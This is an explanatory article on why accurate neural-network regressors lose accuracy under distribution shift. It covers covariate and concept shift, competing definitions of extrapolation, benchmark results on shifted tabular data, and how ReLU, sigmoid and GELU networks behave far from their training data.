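# Why accurate deep learning regressors fail on unexpected data

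## What a regression network learns, and when an input is out of distribution

Regression means predicting a quantity from other information, such as tomorrow's temperature from today's weather, a house's price from its size and street, or how strongly a molecule binds to a protein from its structure. A regressor is a model that makes such predictions, while a classifier predicts a category. *Regression* (Shalizi, 2024) instead uses "regressor" for the input variable. A forecasting model is a regressor that predicts a future quantity. In deep learning, the regressor is a neural network, a function whose output for any input is determined by thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Such a network can be very accurate on new cases that resemble its training data but badly wrong on cases that don't, largely because of how developers fit the weights.

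Take a courier firm that wants to predict how many minutes a delivery will take from its distance and the hour of the day. The firm has records of 10,000 past deliveries. Its developers choose a loss, a number that grows with the gap between prediction and outcome; the usual choice is the square of the gap. A computer then adjusts the weights in many small steps, each in a direction that should lower the average loss over the n training examples. With x for the inputs, y for the outcome and g(x) for the network's prediction, that average is

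(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − g(xᵢ))²

A low value proves little on its own. A large network can fit almost any outcomes, even randomly assigned ones, as a textbook chapter, Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, points out. So the developers withhold some of the records, say 2,000 chosen at random, and compute the average loss on those after training. By then the network no longer changes, and estimating its error is the same problem as estimating any other average from a random sample. The quantity under estimation is the generalisation error, the loss one would expect over an endless stream of further examples from the same distribution. (The estimate loses value if the developers keep going back to the test records to choose among models.)

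All of this assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution. *Dive into Deep Learning* concludes that without this assumption, nothing follows about generalisation unless we make some other assumption about how the distributions relate. A random split makes the assumption true of the test records, and may put one delivery from a snowy afternoon in the training set and another from the same afternoon in the test set. But it doesn't guarantee that next year's deliveries will come from the same distribution. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, observes that held-out data almost always come from the same pool of samples as the training data, while many situations in real operation will differ from that pool. A good test score is therefore evidence of accuracy only on inputs that arrive in the same way as the test inputs did.

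### Squared error and the conditional mean

Squared error has a known best answer. Let m(x) be the conditional mean, the average of the outcome Y over all cases with the input x. Write Y − g(x) as (Y − m(x)) + (m(x) − g(x)), square it, and take the average E over those cases:

E (Y − g(x))² = E (Y − m(x))² + 2 (m(x) − g(x)) · E (Y − m(x)) + (m(x) − g(x))²

= variance of Y at x + (m(x) − g(x))²

The middle term drops out because Y − m(x) averages to zero. The choice of g does not affect the variance, and the remaining square is zero only when g(x) = m(x). Shalizi reaches the same result and calls m the regression function. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) gives the derivation for a neural network, where the variance is the irreducible error and the square is the reducible error.

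The best prediction under squared error need not be a likely outcome. Suppose that of every three deliveries at a certain distance and hour, two take 20 minutes and one takes 65, because a level crossing is sometimes closed. The best prediction is then the conditional mean, 35 minutes, though no delivery takes exactly that time. *A guide for deploying Deep Learning in LHC searches* (2019) notes that absolute error leads to the median instead. In this example, the median is 20 minutes.

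A real network only approximates m. When inputs are continuous, the data rarely contain the same x twice, so every method has to fill in between the points it has. Shalizi treats the choice of method as a choice about how to interpolate, extrapolate and smooth. The model with the lower test error is not always closer to the truth. In his example, 20 noisy observations come from a curve with a small, rapid ripple. A flat line predicted new data slightly better than a fitted ripple of the correct form, with a root mean square error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) of 0.54 against 0.55.

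What matters most for unexpected data is how the errors at different inputs add up. Over the whole training distribution, the reducible part of the loss is

∫ p(x) (m(x) − g(x))² dx

where p(x) is the density of training inputs at x. An error at a rare input therefore costs little, and an error where p(x) is zero costs nothing. Two networks can agree wherever there are data, disagree wildly elsewhere, and have exactly the same expected loss. The architecture and the training procedure then decide what the network outputs there, a matter for "What networks predict far from their training data".

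The support of the training distribution is the region in which training data can occur. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines it formally as the set of points whose every neighbourhood, however small, has positive probability. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that is improbable or impossible under the distribution that produced the training data. The definition has to include improbable inputs because some distributions, such as a bell curve, have the whole line as their support. A value ten standard deviations from the mean is then formally inside the support, although no training set will ever contain one.

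### Kinds of shift

Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur or how often they occur, while the relation between input and target stays the same. Suppose the courier firm wins a contract in the countryside. Long trips become common, but a 30-kilometre trip still takes as long as before.

This alone can raise the mean error sharply. Suppose the network is off by 1 minute on town deliveries, which are 95% of the total, and by 10 minutes on rural ones, which are the other 5%. The mean error is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 minutes. If rural deliveries grow to half of the total, it becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 minutes, nearly four times as much, although neither the network nor the relation between trip and duration has changed. In general, the mean error is 1 + 9q minutes, where q is the rural share. A second network with an error of 1.5 minutes on both groups would have been slightly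 less accurate than the first before the contract (1.5 minutes against 1.45), but would be much more accurate after it (1.5 against 5.5).

The firm could have predicted this, because its test records include rural deliveries. By computing the error for each group separately, it could have worked out the average for any mixture. This method fails for inputs outside the support. If the longest trip in the records is 40 kilometres and the firm now accepts one of 300, it has no test records from which to calculate the error. Leaving the support is still covariate shift by the usual definition, provided the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier of cats and dogs that is trained on photographs and then given only cartoons, which is arguably also a case of leaving the support. In practice, though, leaving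 the support differs a good deal from a change in proportions, because the developers have no evidence about the new cases.

In concept shift, the relation between the inputs and the target changes. For example, if the city lowers its speed limit, the same trips at the same hours take longer. If the network had learned the old conditional mean perfectly and every delivery now takes 6 minutes more, the expected squared error rises by 36 at every input. More records from before the change would not help, because they only provide information about the old mean.

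Chen and Xia show that averaging the difference between the old and new relations over the new inputs fails as a measure of concept shift when the supports do not match. The training distribution determines the conditional mean only where it has probability. At 300 kilometres, the old relation could take any value without contradicting the old data, so the average is not determined either. They instead pair each region of old inputs with nearby new inputs using entropic optimal transport, which looks for a way to move one distribution onto the other with the least total movement, and then compare the outcomes within each pair. Their bound on the error in deployment assumes that the model and the loss change at a limited rate, which is reasonable but was unnecessary with a random test split.

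### Which shifts show in the inputs

Developers often have the new inputs long before they have the new outcomes, so it matters which changes they can detect from the inputs alone. They can spot a departure from the support in a single input, such as a 300-kilometre trip when no training trip was longer than 40. They need a batch of inputs to notice a change in proportions, such as the share of trips that are rural, because each rural trip looks like trips the firm has seen before.

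A monitor that uses only the inputs cannot detect concept shift if the input distribution stays the same, because any alarm computed from x alone then has the same distribution before and after the change. The distribution of outcomes can stay the same too. Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the relation flips from y = x to y = −x. The inputs and outcomes each keep the same distribution, but the old model now gets the sign wrong every time. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) illustrates the problem with two linear regression models on the same inputs and concludes that detecting such a shift requires labelled data, that is, inputs together with their outcomes.

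In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured this blindness in a monitor they built for pretrained classifiers of tabular data, which uses no labels from the new batch. They shuffled the meanings of the classes without changing the inputs. On nine of ten datasets, the monitor's AUROC (a detection score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation) stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift, while the classifiers' accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On the tenth, the AUROC was 0.79 because the sampling had also slightly shifted the inputs. The experiment used classifiers, but the argument depends only on the information available to the monitor, so it also applies to regressors.

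The same experiments included a change in how common each class is. The regression counterpart is target shift, which *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (2021) defines as a change in the distribution of the target while the inputs that go with each target value stay the same. Such a change usually also alters the mixture of inputs, and the monitor scored 0.92 or more on seven of the ten datasets. It missed the change on two datasets where the classes have such similar inputs that the new mixture looks much like the old one.

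For a user, an alarm is also false if the inputs have changed but the regressor is still about as accurate. On two shifts that did no real harm to accuracy, the basic version of Nguyen and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm every time. New inputs are a reason to check a regressor, but they don't show whether it has got worse. The check is quick for the courier, because the outcome arrives within the hour, but for a molecule it may require a laboratory experiment.

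### Two definitions of extrapolation

People often describe failure on OOD inputs as a failure to extrapolate, but "extrapolate" has two definitions in the literature. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, give both and call them "not completely compatible". Under the first, a model extrapolates when test inputs lie outside the support of the training distribution, and under the second, when they lie outside the convex hull of the training points, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. With one input variable, the hull is the interval from the lowest training value to the highest.

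The definitions can disagree in either direction. If the courier has only made trips of under 10 kilometres and of 30 to 40, a 20-kilometre trip is inside the hull but outside the support. With many input variables, a new point inside the support is usually outside the hull. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point from the same ball almost surely falls outside the hull of the old ones unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them, which is about 11 trillion points for d = 100. This happens because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, and a new point near the surface is rarely enclosed by the others.

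Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took features of ImageNet photographs from a pretrained network and measured the share of test images that fell within the convex hull of about a million training images. The share was 90% with 10 randomly chosen features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that every test image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, lies outside the hull of the training images. Networks classify these test images well, and the images come from the same distribution as the training images, but by the convex-hull definition classifying any of them is extrapolation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) accepts that for such data even ordinary generalisation requires extrapolation.

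Balestriero and colleagues conclude that position relative to the hull does not indicate how well a model generalises. That seems right for data with hundreds of variables, but it may go too far for a regressor with three or four. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) grants that a model may do better just outside the hull, close to known points, than inside it where points are sparse, but holds that prediction outside the hull is harder in most practical cases. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) also does not count every point outside the hull as out of distribution, and suggests reporting which features lie outside and by how much. For explaining why accurate regressors fail, the best definition of extrapolation is prediction outside the support, because the training data no longer constrain the answer there. But developers cannot observe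 the support directly, so they must guess from a finite set of points where the distribution ends.

### Messy inputs and deterministic chaos

"Chaotic data" is another phrase with two largely unrelated meanings. In everyday speech it means messy inputs, such as noise, gaps and readings from faulty sensors. For example, a van's satellite receiver fails and the record shows a distance of zero. Whether that input is out of distribution depends on the training records. If 2% of them contain the same fault, the network has probably learned something close to the conditional mean for a distance of zero, which is the average duration of deliveries with a broken receiver, and its prediction will be as accurate as that input allows. If the fault is new, zero may lie outside the support. A fault can also look like concept shift. If a depot starts entering miles instead of kilometres, a recorded 12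 is still an ordinary number, but it now stands for a trip of 19 kilometres.

Deterministic chaos is a property of the system that produces the data. The system's rule contains no randomness, but tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially until they make the forecast useless. "Forecasting chaotic systems" gives the formulas. A standard example is the rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Every value stays between 0 and 1, so a long training record covers the whole range and no later input falls outside the support. One step of the rule is a parabola, which a small network can learn closely. But two starting values that differ by one part in ten billion typically lead to unrelated values after about forty steps, so a forecast that far ahead fails even when the inputs resemble the training data.

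A falling stone is the reverse case. Ignoring air resistance, it falls about 4.9t² metres in t seconds. This system is not chaotic, because a small error in t causes only a small error in the distance. But if a regressor is trained only on the first two seconds, in which the stone falls about 20 metres, an input of ten seconds is five times larger than any in the training data. The true distance is then 490 metres, but a network that fits the training data perfectly may still predict almost any value.

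## How much accuracy is lost on shifted data

In principle, a network's error outside the support of its training data can be any size, as in the falling stone example. On real data, researchers have measured effects ranging from an accuracy loss of a few per cent to errors more than three times as large as those on unshifted data. The loss depends on the data, the model and how the researchers chose the shifted cases.

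Shmuel, Glickman and Lazebnik (2024) made one of the broader comparisons in *Machine and deep learning performance in out-of-distribution regressions*, with more than 40,000 runs on 15 real datasets. Their simpler models included linear regression, nearest neighbours, random forests and XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. They also used TPOT and AutoKeras, which build models automatically, TPOT mostly from classical methods and AutoKeras from neural networks. They gave the models extra inputs derived by symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data. On out-of-distribution cases, these inputs improved the predictions of classical models by 3.70% on average and those of deep models by 10.20%.

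The deep models therefore gained nearly three times as much from the formulas. This suggests, but only indirectly, that they had been missing more of the structure and so had lost more accuracy to begin with. Deep models also have no clear advantage on tabular data. In *A comprehensive benchmark of machine and deep learning models*, the same three researchers note that earlier comparisons often found deep learning no better than gradient-boosted trees, and sometimes worse. XGBoost belongs to this family.

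### Losses under natural shifts

The Shifts datasets, a standard set of tests for regressors, contain shifts that occur in ordinary use. *Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) used three of them. The first has more than four million records from a single year, and the task is to predict the air temperature two metres above the ground from 123 weather features. In the other two, the task is to predict how much power a cargo ship uses from ten inputs of the kind its sensors record every minute. One of these datasets comes from a real ship and the other from a simulation, and each has about half a million records.

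Kolesnikov followed the Shifts procedure, which first splits the records by time into training, validation and test periods. It then splits the validation and test records, by climate for the temperature data and by wind speed for the ships, into an in-domain part that resembles the training data and a shifted part that does not. Even the in-domain test records come from a later period than the training records, so the difference in accuracy between the two parts measures only the extra loss from an unfamiliar climate or wind speed.

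For a plain neural network, the mean absolute error in temperature rose from 1.353 to 1.741 °C on shifted data, an increase of 29%. On the real ship, the error rose from 996 to 1,577 kilowatts, or 58%. On the simulated ship, it rose only from 875 to 933 kilowatts, less than 7%, so a developer who had tested only in simulation would have greatly underestimated the loss of accuracy on the real ship. Kolesnikov also tried nine training methods meant to make networks more robust to such shifts, and none beat ordinary training by a significant margin. On the real ship, the best of them had an error of 1,531 kilowatts on shifted data, while the result for ordinary training varied by about 133 kilowatts between repetitions.

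Other standard tests hold out whole countries or years from the training data. In PovertyMap, a network estimates the wealth of areas in the held-out countries from satellite images. In a test of drug–target interactions, a network predicts how strongly a drug binds to a protein, using records from the held-out years. *Curvature Enhanced Data Augmentation for Regression* (Kaufman and Azencot, 2025) reports R, the correlation between predictions and outcomes, for both tests. On PovertyMap, ordinary training reached an average of 0.80 but only 0.50 in the worst group. On drug–target binding, it reached 0.483, and the best method, which adds generated training examples that follow the curvature of the data, reached 0.511.

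The square of a correlation is the share of variance that a straight-line function of the predictions could account for. For wealth, a correlation of 0.80 means 64%, and 0.50 means 25%. For drug–target binding, the best method accounts for about 26%, compared with 23% for ordinary training. These figures measure accuracy after the shift, so they don't show how much was lost. Correlation also misses some errors that a shift can cause. If a network predicted twice the true wealth for every area in a new country, the correlation would still be 1. That error may not matter to a chemist who only needs to rank candidate drugs, but it would matter to an aid agency that has to decide whether an area falls below a fixed threshold.

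The lockdowns of spring 2020 brought a more abrupt change. On a cold Tuesday, a model that had learned to forecast electricity demand from the calendar and the weather would have predicted the demand of an ordinary working day, even though many offices and factories had closed. This is a case of concept shift. Kaufman and Azencot also compared seven ways of training a network on household electricity records. When the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, all seven had an RMSE between 0.057 and 0.059. A developer can't tell from a test like that which of the seven would cope best with a lockdown.

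### Harder cases or worse predictions

Error can rise on shifted data even when the network is no worse at its task, because part of the squared error is the variance of the outcome given the inputs, which no network can remove. If a ship's power use fluctuates more in strong winds, even a perfect network will have a larger error in those conditions. To separate this variance from the network's own mistakes, one could train a second network on plenty of data from the new conditions. The second network's error is a rough guide to how hard the cases are.

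Shifted data can also be easier to predict. On the simulated ship, when Kolesnikov chose the training settings by their in-domain accuracy, the plain network's error was 797 kilowatts on the in-domain validation records and 751 on the shifted ones. On the test records, the error was higher on the shifted data, at 1,022 kilowatts compared with 798 in domain.

In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by using data without noise. They turned 114 mathematical problems into small computer programs, each of which generated a table of 2,048 rows. In one example, an item priced at $125 costs $108 after a 20% discount and 8% tax. The regressor must predict the result from the other numbers in the row. Since these inputs determine the result exactly, a perfect regressor would make no errors, and any accuracy lost after a shift is due to the regressor.

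Cheng and colleagues split each table once at random and once by sorting the rows by the result and holding out the highest fifth. In the second split, most held-out rows have every main input within the range of its training values, but the combination of inputs is new. For example, an expensive item, a small discount and a high tax rate may each be common in the training rows, but the rows that combine all three are in the test set. The program is the same for both sets, so this is covariate shift, and the held-out combinations lie outside the support.

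The main results concern 100 tables made from school-level problems, each with 102 training rows and 26 test rows. One measure is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average of the test answers. TabPFN v2.5, a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables, had a median R² of 0.999 on the random split and 0.76 on the highest fifth. The other eight methods, four based on trees and four of other kinds, including neural networks, all had negative medians on the highest fifth.

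Some of this fall comes from the way R² is calculated. R² compares the squared error with the variance of the test answers, and the highest fifth of the answers usually covers a narrower range than the whole set. If the answers were spread evenly, their variance would be 25 times smaller in the highest fifth. The same mean squared error that gives an R² of 0.999 over the whole range would then give 1 − 25 × 0.001 = 0.975. For R² to fall to 0.76, the mean squared error would have to be almost ten times as large, and the RMSE about three times as large. Under this assumption, the loss of accuracy is substantial, but much smaller than the rise in unexplained variance from 0.1% to 24% suggests.

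Cheng and colleagues also measured how often the prediction was exactly right after rounding to a whole number. For TabPFN v2.5, the share fell from 39.5% to 7.8%. A model can have a high R² without ever being exactly right. If its predictions are always too high by 1 and the answers have a variance of 100, its R² is 0.99. R² is probably the more useful measure for forecasting demand, but the amount on an invoice has to be exact.

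The training rows usually contained enough information to do better. PySR, a program for symbolic regression, gave the exact answer for 76.1% of the held-out rows and got every held-out row right in 72 of the 100 tables. Even a polynomial of degree two was exactly right on 38.0%. The comparison isn't quite even, because PySR and the polynomial received only the main inputs, while the other methods also received many derived columns, such as whether a number is odd. School problems also have the kind of short formulas that PySR searches for. On 13 tables made from competition problems, PySR got only 15.7% exactly right, though TabPFN v2.5 got none.

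These results also don't show a clear divide between deep and classical methods. The tree-based models cannot predict a value above the highest training answer, and nearly all of the held-out answers were above it. But RealMLP, a neural network without that limit, had a lower median R² (−4.35) than XGBoost (−4.06). Always predicting the highest training answer would have scored −1.67, better than both. Performance seems to depend most on whether the form of the model suits the rule behind the data, which is discussed in "What networks predict far from their training data".

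### Whether accuracy carries over

For many models and shifts, a developer who picks the model with the best ordinary test score also gets the best one for shifted data, although that model may still lose a lot of accuracy. *Introducing ’Inside’ Out of Distribution* (Lazebnik, 2024) reports that Miller and colleagues (2021) found a strong correlation between performance in and out of distribution, which weakened for samples further from the centre of the training data.

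The results of Cheng and colleagues partly fit this pattern. Of their nine tabular methods, TabPFN v2.5 had the most exact answers on both splits, and its predecessor, TabPFN v2, came second on both. But the pattern does not hold when models of a different form are included. A log-linear model, which assumes that the inputs multiply together, got 25.2% of answers right on the random split and TabPFN v2 got 25.3%, so that split could not show which of the two to prefer. On the highest fifth, the log-linear model got 21.8% right and TabPFN v2 only 3.8%.

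The pattern also fails when the same model gets more data. With 2,048 rows per table instead of 128, TabPFN v2.5's share of exact answers rose from 39.5% to 62.0% on the random split, but only from 7.8% to 8.2% on the highest fifth. TabPFN v2's share rose from 25.3% to 46.4% on the random split and fell from 3.8% to 1.9% on the highest fifth. More rows did bring TabM, another neural network, closer to the right answers on the highest fifth, where its median R² rose from below zero to 0.455, but its answers were still rarely exact.

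Kolesnikov's results contain a clearer conflict. For each training method, he tried 20 random combinations of training settings. His main results use the combination with the lowest error on the shifted validation records. He also chose a combination using the in-domain validation records, as a developer without shifted data would have to. The table gives the plain network's mean absolute errors on the test records under both choices.

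| Test | Chosen on shifted data: in-domain error | Chosen on shifted data: shifted error | Chosen on in-domain data: in-domain error | Chosen on in-domain data: shifted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ship (kW) | 996 | 1,577 | 619 | 2,253 |
| Simulated ship (kW) | 875 | 933 | 798 | 1,022 |
| Air temperature (°C) | 1.353 | 1.741 | 1.291 | 1.803 |

On all three datasets, the choice with the lower in-domain error had the higher error on shifted data. For the real ship, the in-domain error fell by 38% but the shifted error rose by 43%, leaving it at 3.6 times the in-domain error. More elaborate networks didn't help either. One that encodes each number in a richer way before processing it had an in-domain error of 879 kilowatts with ordinary training, compared with 996 for the plain network, but its shifted error was 2,215 kilowatts.

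The evidence is too mixed to conclude that better in-domain accuracy generally makes a regressor worse on shifted data. When Kolesnikov chose the settings by in-domain accuracy, the correlation between in-domain and shifted error across his ten training methods, calculated here from his published averages, was about −0.70 for the real ship, −0.03 for temperature and 0.44 for the simulated ship. A positive correlation means that methods with lower error in domain also tend to have lower error after the shift. With only ten methods, the 0.44 could easily have arisen by chance, but the −0.70 for the real ship is hard to reconcile with a general rule that accuracy carries over.

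Accuracy probably carries over when the shifted cases depend on the same parts of the learned function as the ordinary ones. For example, if a courier makes the same kinds of trips in different proportions, a network that is closer to the conditional mean for every kind of trip will still be more accurate. The test score can't be used to predict which network will be more accurate on inputs outside the support of the training distribution.

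Some comparisons make accurate models look worse than they are because they report the loss of accuracy as the ratio of error on shifted data to error on ordinary data. If more training data reduce a regressor's error on ordinary data from 2 to 1 but leave its error on shifted data at 10, the ratio doubles from 5 to 10, even though error hasn't increased on either kind of data. In simulations with five input features, Lazebnik found that this ratio rose from 4.4 with 100 samples to 8.6 with 100,000. Some or all of that rise may come from a better fit to the ordinary data. The absolute error on shifted data is more useful for choosing a model.

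### How the choice of split decides the answer

Before anyone can measure a loss, they need a rule that marks some cases as out of distribution. According to Lazebnik, the most common rule for regression is probably the Mahalanobis distance. For an input x, with μ the mean of the training inputs and S their covariance matrix, it is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

With one input variable, this distance is the number of standard deviations between x and the mean. It works well when the data form a single cluster, but it cannot detect a gap in the middle. The courier firm's trips, for example, are either under 10 kilometres or between 30 and 40. If the two groups are equally common and the trips are spread evenly within each, the mean is 20 kilometres. A 20-kilometre trip then has a distance of zero, the most ordinary value possible, although the firm has never made a trip of that length.

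Lazebnik separates "inside" cases, which fall in a gap between training values, from "outside" cases, which fall beyond the lowest or highest value. He generated artificial datasets with both kinds of shift, used TPOT to find a good model for each, and compared the errors. The normalised RMSE was 6.1 when the shift lay wholly inside the training ranges and 9.4 when it lay wholly outside. Both kinds of shift seriously reduced accuracy, but holding out the extremes will on average produce a larger loss than removing values from the middle. Because the data are artificial and TPOT mostly builds classical models, the exact figures may not apply to neural networks.

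A split can also look harder than it is. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues examined tests in which a model predicts properties of materials with a chemistry or structural symmetry it has not seen. Their 2024 preprint of the study concludes that most such tests, which researchers define by rule of thumb, are not really difficult and measure only interpolation. For example, if a researcher holds out every compound that contains a certain element, but the training data include many compounds of chemically similar elements, the held-out compounds may differ little in the respects that affect the prediction.

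Li and colleagues warn that such tests overstate both how well models generalise and how much they benefit from larger networks and more data. Cheng and colleagues' tables show how this could happen. Sixteen times as many rows raised TabPFN v2.5's share of exact answers by 22.5 percentage points on the random split, but by only 0.4 on the highest fifth. A researcher whose "shifted" test was really interpolation would probably see a gain close to the first figure and conclude that more data had solved the problem.

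An average over groups can also hide differences in the worst group. On PovertyMap, two of the training methods that Kaufman and Azencot compare have the same average correlation, 0.81. Both create extra training examples by blending existing ones, but the method that prefers to blend examples with similar outcomes has a correlation of 0.53 in the worst group, compared with 0.46 for the other. An agency's choice between the two might therefore matter for people in that group.

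A model's error under one genuine shift may be a poor guide to its error under the next. For the real ship, Kolesnikov chose the plain network's settings using shifted validation records. Its error was 628 kilowatts on those records, well below its in-domain error of 1,002, but 1,577 on the shifted test records. The validation error is low partly because he picked the settings that did best on those records, but the other nine methods showed the same reversal. "Testing regressors before deployment" describes how evaluators design splits with this in mind, including splits for predicting vehicle paths.

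## What networks predict far from their training data

A network's predictions outside the support of its training data follow patterns, even though the data do not determine them. Some networks' predictions continue in a straight line away from the data, while others drift back towards the average training outcome. The pattern depends on the architecture, the training procedure and how the new inputs differ from the training inputs.

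The straight lines come from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which many networks use. It leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so relu(z) = max(0, z). A unit in the first layer applies the ReLU to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant called a bias. With a single input, each unit's output is therefore flat on one side of a breakpoint and a sloping line on the other. The network's output is a weighted sum of these unit outputs, so it is a straight line between neighbouring breakpoints, where no unit switches on or off. Extra layers create more breakpoints, but always a finite number, so the output follows a single straight line beyond the outermost breakpoint on each side. With several inputs, flat boundaries replace the breakpoints, and the output still eventually becomes a straight line along any straight path away from the data.

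### A network that almost matches x²

Two units are enough for a fair approximation of x² between 0 and 1:

f(x) = 0.5·relu(x) + relu(x − 0.5)

The slope is 0.5 from x = 0 to x = 0.5 and 1.5 after that. Between 0 and 1, the network's error is at most 0.0625. It is exactly right at 0, 0.5 and 1, and its largest errors are in the middle of each piece, where it gives 0.125 instead of 0.0625 at x = 0.25 and 0.625 instead of 0.5625 at x = 0.75. At x = 3, however, it gives 1.5 + 2.5 = 4 instead of 9, and at x = 10 it gives 14.5 instead of 100. Both units output 0 when x is negative, so at x = −3 the network gives 0 instead of 9.

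Fitting the training data more closely hardly improves predictions far from it. If straight pieces of width h join points on a curve, the gap between the pieces and the curve is at most h²/8 times the curve's largest second derivative, as Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exactness at Inference*. The second derivative of x² is 2, so the largest error with pieces of width 0.5 is 0.0625. With a hundred pieces of width 0.01, the largest error between 0 and 1 is 2,500 times smaller, at 0.000025. But the last piece then has a slope of 1.99, so the prediction at x = 3 only rises from 4 to 4.98. More pieces would never raise it past 5, because the last piece's slope approaches 2, the slope of the curve at x = 1.

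Rocha and colleagues also trained networks with 12 hidden units to match x² between −3 and 3. As they raised the number of examples from 5 to 150, the error inside that range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of breakpoints the network used rose only from 10 to 12. The extra examples mostly moved the breakpoints to better places.

The same thing happens with the falling stone from the first section. A ReLU network that matched the stone's speed at two seconds, and had no breakpoint after that, would predict that the stone had fallen about 176 metres at ten seconds instead of 490.

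### Linear extrapolation along rays

A finite number of pieces guarantees only that predictions eventually become straight, and the last breakpoint could lie far beyond the data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove a stronger result for two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error. They assume that the network is infinitely wide, that its weights start at random values with a particular scaling, and that gradient descent adjusts them in infinitely small steps. Under these conditions, known as the neural tangent kernel regime, training is equivalent to kernel regression, an older method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs.

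Take any direction v from the origin and follow the ray tv outward as t increases. For every step h > 0,

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β_v as t → ∞

so the slope settles at a constant β_v, which depends on the training data and the direction. The distance needed to get within ε of that slope grows in proportion to 1/ε. Predictions can have different slopes along different rays, so the network as a whole need not be linear.

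No real network is infinitely wide, so Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary ReLU networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. R² was always above 0.99, so the predictions became almost straight as soon as they left the data. As expected, the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. With suitable training settings, they did extrapolate the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is straight along every ray. Wu and colleagues later extended the theorem to networks with more than two layers.

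If the true relation is linear, a straight continuation can be exactly right. Xu and colleagues prove that the network then converges to the true relation everywhere as the number of examples grows, provided the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. Ordinary linear regression needs less coverage. Trained only on positive values of x, it can still recover y = x for negative ones, because no other straight line fits. A ReLU network needs examples on both sides of zero because it can also represent y = |x|, which is identical to y = x for positive x. In the experiments, errors became much larger when some inputs were always positive in the training data or when one never changed.

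### Other activation functions

A unit's activation is the function it applies to its weighted sum, and ReLU is one of several in use. Sigmoid and tanh units level off in both directions, so a network that ends with a weighted sum of them does too. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on x² between −3 and 3, where the highest value was 9, and its predictions leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Such a network's predictions can therefore exceed the training outcomes, but only by a limited amount.

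Networks of GELU units, which are common in transformers, usually diverge on both sides when fitted to x². A single GELU unit rises in a straight line on one side and goes to zero on the other. Units with positive input weights grow to the right and units with negative ones grow to the left, and a network that fits x² usually has both. In one network that Rocha and colleagues trained, 34 of the 64 hidden units had positive weights and 30 had negative ones. The network predicted about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where x² is 40,000. Across five widths and three random starts, 14 of 15 networks diverged on both sides. The exception fitted the data poorly, and all its weights had ended up positive. Closer to the data, between −6 and 6, the GELU network followed x² better than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did.

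A network can extrapolate better if its activation resembles the true relation. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolate tanh functions well if the training range is wide enough, and that two-layer networks with a squaring activation extrapolate quadratics well. Four-layer networks with the squaring activation do not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

Networks that multiply learned quantities together can also curve outside the data. Wu and colleagues prove that polynomial networks of degree N, in the same infinitely wide regime, follow a polynomial of degree at most N along each ray. They also say such a network recovers a quadratic exactly if the training set contains a point in each direction of an orthogonal basis and its negative. This is plausible with one input, but those points alone cannot be enough with several, because the product of any two different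 inputs is zero at all of them. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (Chrysos, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists many recent language and image models that multiply features in this way, so we cannot assume that every modern network extrapolates in a straight line.

Even with the right activation, training can fail to find the right function. In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) tested the "snake" activation, x + sin²(ax), which was designed for repeating signals. In one experiment, the data came from a single snake function with a = 1, and the model was a single snake unit that started with a between 0.7 and 1.3. Only a small minority of training runs found a = 1. The others settled at nearby values, so their predictions drift further out of phase with the true function every cycle.

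### Drift towards the average

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found quite different behaviour in networks that take images or text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions moved towards one fixed value. This value was often close to the optimal constant solution, the single prediction c that minimises the training loss when the network ignores the input:

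c* = argmin over c of (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ)

With squared error, c* is the average training outcome, which for the courier firm would be the mean duration of all past deliveries. Some regressors output a standard deviation as well as a mean and learn both by minimizing the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, a loss that falls as the network assigns higher probability to the true outcome. Their optimal constant output is the mean and standard deviation of all the training outcomes. A network that drifts towards it predicts a value less specific to the input, with more uncertainty.

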